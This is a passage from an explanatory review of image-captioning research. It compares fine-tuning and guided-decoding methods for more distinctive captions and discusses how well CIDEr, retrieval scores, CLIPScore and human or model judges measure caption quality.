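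This can overshoot. If 60% of writers chose "sitting", 20% "floating" and 20% "docked", full training would make the product match those shares. To offset the frozen copy, the trained copy would have to give "docked" a probability of 0.76 on its own. Honda and colleagues found that generating captions from the trained copy alone was unstable, and tried two remedies. One lowers $\beta$ to 0.1 during training, which in this example would leave "docked" at 0.25. The other keeps $\beta$ at 1 and generates captions from the product too, so that decoding matches training.

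### The repairs on one baseline

Honda and colleagues also ran several earlier methods on the same Transformer design, which makes their results much easier to compare than results taken from different papers. CIDErBtw weighting favours reference captions that overlap little with those of similar images, and entailment weighting favours more detailed references. Honda and colleagues computed R@1 with VSE++.

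| Training | CIDEr | R@1 | Different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr training, the baseline | 127.7 | 26.6 | 753 |
| CIDErBtw weighting | 128.2 | 27.7 | 837 |
| Entailment weighting | 129.1 | 29.8 | 876 |
| Cross-entropy and CIDEr together | 123.8 | 27.3 | 1,083 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 118.7 | 30.6 | 1,458 |
| Weighted fine-tuning | 103.1 | 32.5 | 1,776 |
| Weighted, matching decoding | 107.3 | 33.5 | 1,964 |

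The three fine-tuned versions have the highest R@1, and even the plain version's gain of 4 points is more than four standard errors. But entailment weighting comes within a point of plain fine-tuning on R@1, and its CIDEr is 10 points higher. The gap is clearer at R@10, where plain fine-tuning scored 75.7 and entailment weighting 73.4. On this Transformer, entailment weighting therefore gives much of the improvement without lowering CIDEr. But on UpDown, it raised R@1 only from 21.1 to 21.5, while plain fine-tuning raised it to 25.0.

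Fine-tuning is also much faster if a CIDEr-trained model already exists. The plain version took about 7 minutes on a single GPU, and the weighted version took about 11. The other three methods in the table took between 69 and 101 hours.

Honda and colleagues chose the learning rate and $\beta$ by R@1 on the validation images, so the table shows fine-tuning at the settings that most favour retrieval. Gentler settings might have lowered CIDEr less, as their tests of two other weightings suggest. Anti-focal loss, which multiplies each word's loss by one plus its probability, gave a CIDEr of 120.5 and an R@1 of 30.0. Focal loss, which multiplies it by one minus the probability, gave 116.5 and 31.2. The weighted version with matching decoding scored 3.5 points higher than anti-focal loss on R@1 and 13 points lower on CIDEr. Each figure comes from a single training run.

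The Att2in results include two more methods. DiscCap adds a retrieval loss to the CIDEr reward. Visual Paraphrase uses one decoder to write a simple caption and another to rewrite it as a more complex one. Honda and colleagues took both methods' scores from the Visual Paraphrase paper instead of rerunning the methods.

| Att2in model | CIDEr | R@1 | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr training | 117.4 | 16.3 | 9.3 |
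| DiscCap | 114.2 | 21.6 | 9.3 |
| Visual Paraphrase | 86.9 | 26.3 | 12.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 115.4 | 20.1 | 9.0 |
| Weighted, matching decoding | 109.3 | 21.1 | 9.4 |

DiscCap did at least as well here as weighted fine-tuning on both scores, so the main advantage of fine-tuning over a retrieval reward is that it takes less compute. Visual Paraphrase has the highest R@1 by far, but its captions are over a third longer and its CIDEr is the lowest.

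The gains from fine-tuning were slightly smaller on VinVL, a stronger model pretrained on a large set of image-text pairs. Plain fine-tuning raised R@1 from 36.1 to 39.2 and lowered CIDEr from 140.9 to 126.0. Weighting added at most 0.4 points to R@1.

### More words do not always make captions more distinctive

Honda and colleagues conclude that limited vocabulary was the major cause of low distinctiveness, but some of their results complicate this. Training the Transformer on cross-entropy and CIDEr together produced a larger vocabulary than entailment weighting (1,083 different words compared with 876) but a lower R@1. Nucleus sampling from the baseline raised the number of different words from 753 to 1,053, but R@1 only from 26.6 to 26.9.

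A model can also write distinctive captions with a small vocabulary. Honda and colleagues tested the Transformer that Cho and colleagues had trained on CLIP similarity plus grammar. It used 952 different words, compared with 1,174 for its cross-entropy counterpart, but its R@1 was higher, at 44.2 compared with 26.2. Its captions averaged 13.0 words instead of 9.4, so it could combine a larger number of common words to narrow down the image. R@1 was computed with VSE++, which had no part in the model's reward, so the high score is more convincing than one computed with CLIP. Fine-tuning this model raised R@1 slightly, to 45.5, and recovered 8 points of CIDEr.

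Rarity is also a poor guide to how specific a word is. The fine-tuned Transformer changed "a sheep laying on the grass in a field" to "an animal that is laying down on some grass", and in another caption "man" became "person". Both new words are rarer in COCO than the old ones but less informative. For a third image, the baseline wrote the familiar "a living room with a couch and a table", and the fine-tuned model wrote "a living room filled with white furniture and red walls". The new caption omits the couch but adds two colours that could distinguish this room from others. The loss doesn't compare images, so it doesn't favour the red walls over the vaguer "furniture".

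### Good captions can have a low CIDEr

Human captions also score low on CIDEr. In Honda and colleagues' test, they scored 88.4, lower than any of the fine-tuned Transformers.

People nonetheless rate human captions higher. In *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021) compared human captions with those of four models on 500 COCO test images. Four of the researchers scored each caption from 1 to 5 for precision (accuracy) and for recall (how much of the important content it covers), without knowing which captions came from people. After small deductions for faults such as bad grammar, human captions averaged 4.56 and those of the best model, VinVL-large, averaged 4.25. But VinVL-large had the higher CIDEr score, 141.8 compared with 111.5 for the human captions.

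A caption's CIDEr score can depend heavily on word choice. In an example from Kasai and colleagues, "A red fire hydrant spewing water on a street" scored 139.2, and the same sentence with "spraying" instead of "spewing" scored 205.2. People rated the two captions equally. They rated a human-written caption higher because it also mentioned the rainbow in the spray, but its CIDEr score was only 120.5.

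Honda and colleagues give similar examples from fine-tuning. "A dog laying on top of a couch" became "a dog curled up asleep on a cushion", which fits the picture, but CIDEr fell from 133.3 to 38.7 because no reference contained the new words. For another image, "a herd of cows grazing in a field of grass" became "a herd of cattle grazing on a dry grass field", and CIDEr fell from 172.2 to 74.0, even though two of the five references mentioned that the field was dry.

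This shows that a good caption can have a low CIDEr, but a bad one can too. CIDEr and human ratings put the four models that Kasai and colleagues tested in the same order. UpDown came last on both, with a CIDEr of 110.7 and a human rating of 3.88. So when all the captions came from machines, a lower CIDEr did go with worse captions. Captions from fine-tuned models may be an exception, but the low CIDEr of human captions can't establish that.

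### Whether the new words are correct

Honda and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by counting the words in each model's captions that appear in none of the image's references. They measured how rare these words are by their average frequency rank in the training captions, where the most common word has rank 1. They also reported three scores that use the image. CLIPScore is the image-caption similarity that Cho and colleagues used as a reward, and RefCLIPScore combines it with the caption's similarity to the references. TIGEr measures how closely the caption matches the same parts of the image as the references do.

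| Transformer captions | CIDEr | Words not in references | Average rank | CLIPScore | RefCLIPScore | TIGEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr training | 127.7 | 7,824 | 130 | 75.0 | 81.3 | 75.0 |
| Cross-entropy only | 112.2 | 10,661 | 166 | 74.8 | 80.9 | 74.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 118.7 | 9,397 | 296 | 75.6 | 81.5 | 75.2 |
| Weighted fine-tuning | 103.1 | 11,930 | 380 | 75.8 | 81.2 | 74.8 |
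| Weighted, matching decoding | 107.3 | 11,673 | 461 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 75.2 |
| Human | 88.4 | 17,963 | 816 | 77.7 | 82.0 | 73.3 |

The cross-entropy model and the weighted models use a similar number of words that are missing from the references, but the weighted models' missing words are much rarer. Honda and colleagues argue that even a correct rare word is likely to be missing from five references, whereas a missing common word is more likely to be wrong. The CLIPScores fit this argument, since they fall slightly for the cross-entropy model and rise for the fine-tuned models. Human captions have the most missing words, the rarest missing words and the highest CLIPScore, although their count is inflated because they are compared with one fewer reference.

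A rare word can still be wrong, so the argument depends on the image-based scores, which are mixed. Plain fine-tuning and the weighted version with matching decoding beat the baseline on all three scores. The weighted version with ordinary decoding beat it only on CLIPScore and was slightly below it on the other two. Human captions also get lower TIGEr scores than every model in the table, which makes TIGEr a doubtful measure of captions that resemble human ones.

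CLIPScore has a more serious weakness, because it measures nearly the same thing as retrieval. A caption that is closer to its own image in one image-text model will often be closer in another, so rises in R@1 and CLIPScore are not independent evidence. Broken captions can also score very well. In *Guiding image captioning models toward more specific captions*, Kornblith, Li and colleagues (2023) list a CLIPScore of 86.0, 8 points above the human captions, for the model Cho and colleagues trained on CLIP similarity alone, whose captions ended in jumbled keywords.

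*An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (Ahmadi, 2023) found that CLIPScore often misses fine-grained errors and is largely insensitive to sentence structure, though it does respond to the number of times a caption mentions objects in the image. Kasai and colleagues found that CLIPScore's correlation with human ratings was 0.28 for recall and 0.17 for precision, while CIDEr's was 0.11 for recall and 0.21 for precision. The main worry about rare words is that some are wrong, which is a problem of precision, and CLIPScore is, if anything, the weaker measure of precision.

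Honda and colleagues also rely on CLIP-based scores generally agreeing with people better than CIDEr does, but that advantage depends on which captions are rated. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) reports that on Composite, an older set of ratings with no model-written captions, the rank correlation with human judgement is 0.538 for CLIPScore and 0.377 for CIDEr. On Polaris, which has 131,000 judgements and includes captions from ten models, the correlations are nearly equal, at 0.523 for CLIPScore and 0.521 for CIDEr.

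### Human ratings of the fine-tuned captions

Because the automatic scores are in doubt, human judgments of the captions are important. Honda and colleagues had five Mechanical Turk workers rate the captions of 50 test images. The workers scored correctness and fluency out of 5. For distinctiveness, they compared each caption with the baseline's, and a score of 3 meant that both gave the same information.

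| Training | Distinctiveness | Correctness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr training | 3.00 | 4.42 | 4.83 |
| Weighted fine-tuning | 3.34 | 4.45 | 4.84 |
| Entailment weighting | 3.18 | 4.54 | 4.76 |

The workers rated the version with ordinary decoding, whose CIDEr score had fallen the most. They found its captions more distinctive and no less correct or fluent, so the 25-point fall doesn't seem to reflect a large drop in quality.

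However, a sample of 50 images could easily miss a smaller drop. If the new words had put a serious mistake into one more caption in every twenty, only two or three captions in the sample would be affected, and even if each lost two points for correctness, the average would fall by just 0.1. The distinctiveness rating also measures only whether a caption seems to contain more characteristic detail. Unlike in Luo and colleagues' test, nobody had to find the right image among similar ones.

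### A larger test with guided decoding

Kornblith and colleagues provide evidence from nearly 5,000 images, using a method that also trades CIDEr for more specific captions. They fine-tuned a captioning model on COCO with cross-entropy and hid the image in half of the training examples. The same model can therefore estimate a word's probability with the image, $p(w \mid I)$, and without it, $p(w)$. At each step, the model picks the word with the highest value of

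$$\log p(w) + \gamma\,\bigl[\log p(w \mid I) - \log p(w)\bigr],$$

where both probabilities also depend on the preceding words. With $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary greedy decoding. A higher $\gamma$ favours words that the image makes much more likely than they would otherwise be.

Suppose "car" has a probability of 0.50 with the image and 0.05 without it, while "station", the start of "station wagon", has probabilities of 0.20 and 0.001. Ordinary decoding picks "car". At $\gamma = 2$ the choice depends on $p(w \mid I)^2/p(w)$, which is 5 for "car" and 40 for "station", so guidance picks "station". Honda and colleagues' loss counteracts words that a CIDEr-trained model favours for the same image, whereas guidance counteracts words a model would favour for any image. A vague word such as "animal" should gain less from guidance, because many images make it more likely.

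Kornblith and colleagues also captioned 8,580 photographs of dogs from 120 breeds and checked which breeds the captions named. The last two columns below combine how often a caption named a breed with how often that name was right. They used CLIP to compute R@1, so the values aren't comparable with those of Honda and colleagues.

| $\gamma$ | CIDEr | R@1 | Captions naming the right breed | Captions naming a wrong breed |
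|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 126.1 | 26.5 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1.2 | 124.1 | 31.3 | 4.3% | 1.9% |
| 1.5 | 113.2 | 36.6 | 11.1% | 4.8% |
| 2.0 | 78.6 | 44.6 | 24.8% | 17.6% |
| 3.0 | 41.7 | 49.4 | 35.7% | 31.3% |

With light guidance ($\gamma = 1.2$), R@1 rises by 5 points and CIDEr falls by only 2. Up to $\gamma = 1.5$, the captions gain more than two right breeds for every wrong one. Between 1.5 and 2.0, CIDEr falls by 35 points and the captions gain almost as many wrong breeds as right ones. R@1 keeps rising over this range, so it doesn't reflect the change. CIDEr can't distinguish wrong breeds from right ones either if the references only use the word "dog", but its steep fall coincides with the point where the added detail becomes unreliable.

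The captions gain detail without getting longer, averaging 9.6 words at $\gamma = 1$ and 9.3 at $\gamma = 2$. But their grammar gets worse. One caption at $\gamma = 2$ reads "skis and pair of skis on linoleum floor", and at $\gamma = 3$ the model produces non-words such as "dingroomy".

For the human evaluation, crowd workers compared the captions generated at $\gamma = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$ for 4,945 COCO test images, with one rating per image. Some workers answered one of the two questions, and others answered both on the same form.

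| Question | Prefer $\gamma = 1$ | Prefer $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Better, asked alone | 48.0% | 49.8% |
| More descriptive, asked alone | 47.7% | 49.5% |
| Better, asked together | 50.5% | 46.6% |
| More descriptive, asked together | 45.8% | 52.7% |

The first two differences could easily be due to chance, while the last two are statistically significant. A loss of 47 CIDEr points therefore had at most a small effect on which captions people preferred. A gap that large between two ordinary captioning models would normally suggest that one was far worse.

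The even split may partly reflect careless ratings, since random answers would pull every result towards 50%. Workers who judged only descriptiveness barely favoured the captions at $\gamma = 2$, even though these name breeds and species much more often. Still, with this many images, the test would probably have detected a drop in quality as large as the drop in CIDEr implies.

Another experiment by Kornblith and colleagues shows how much style alone can change CIDEr. They took a model trained only on web images with short, poor captions and combined its word scores with those of a separate language model. When the language model's prompt contained 20 COCO captions, without their images, CIDEr rose from 21.8 to 57.4, while R@1 rose only from 9.0 to 14.4. The sentences became more like COCO captions, but some contained new mistakes, such as mentioning a zebra in a picture of two elephants.

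Kornblith and colleagues conclude that neither reference-based scores nor image-text similarity scores are adequate. Reference-based scores penalise captions that are more specific than the human ones, even if people would prefer them, and image-text similarity scores can reward gibberish. Both studies suggest that a fall of 10 or 15 CIDEr points after a change that favours rarer words is, by itself, weak evidence about quality. A much larger fall is a reason to check for wrong details and bad grammar, which R@1 and CLIPScore may miss.

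### Judging long captions

Both kinds of score become less useful for the long captions of large vision-language models. In tests by Sarto and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 scored a CIDEr of 69.6 when asked for a brief description and 0.3 when it wrote about 50 words.

Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CapArena*, collected over 6,000 human votes between pairs of detailed captions written by 14 models and by people. Ranking the models by CIDEr gave a correlation of −0.279 with the ranking from the votes, and ranking them by CLIPScore gave −0.574. With so few models, the CIDEr figure could be due to chance, but neither score helps in choosing between the models. When GPT-4o was given the image and both captions and picked the better one, its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.930 with the human ranking.

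Newer work has adopted this kind of evaluation. *RubiCap* (2026), which trains models to write detailed captions, relies on judgements by strong models and a human comparison, and includes BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE only "for completeness". But model judges are less reliable for single captions than for whole models. In Cheng and colleagues' data, when two captions came from models of similar quality, GPT-4o's choice matched the human vote 56% of the time, and people agreed with one another only 62% of the time.
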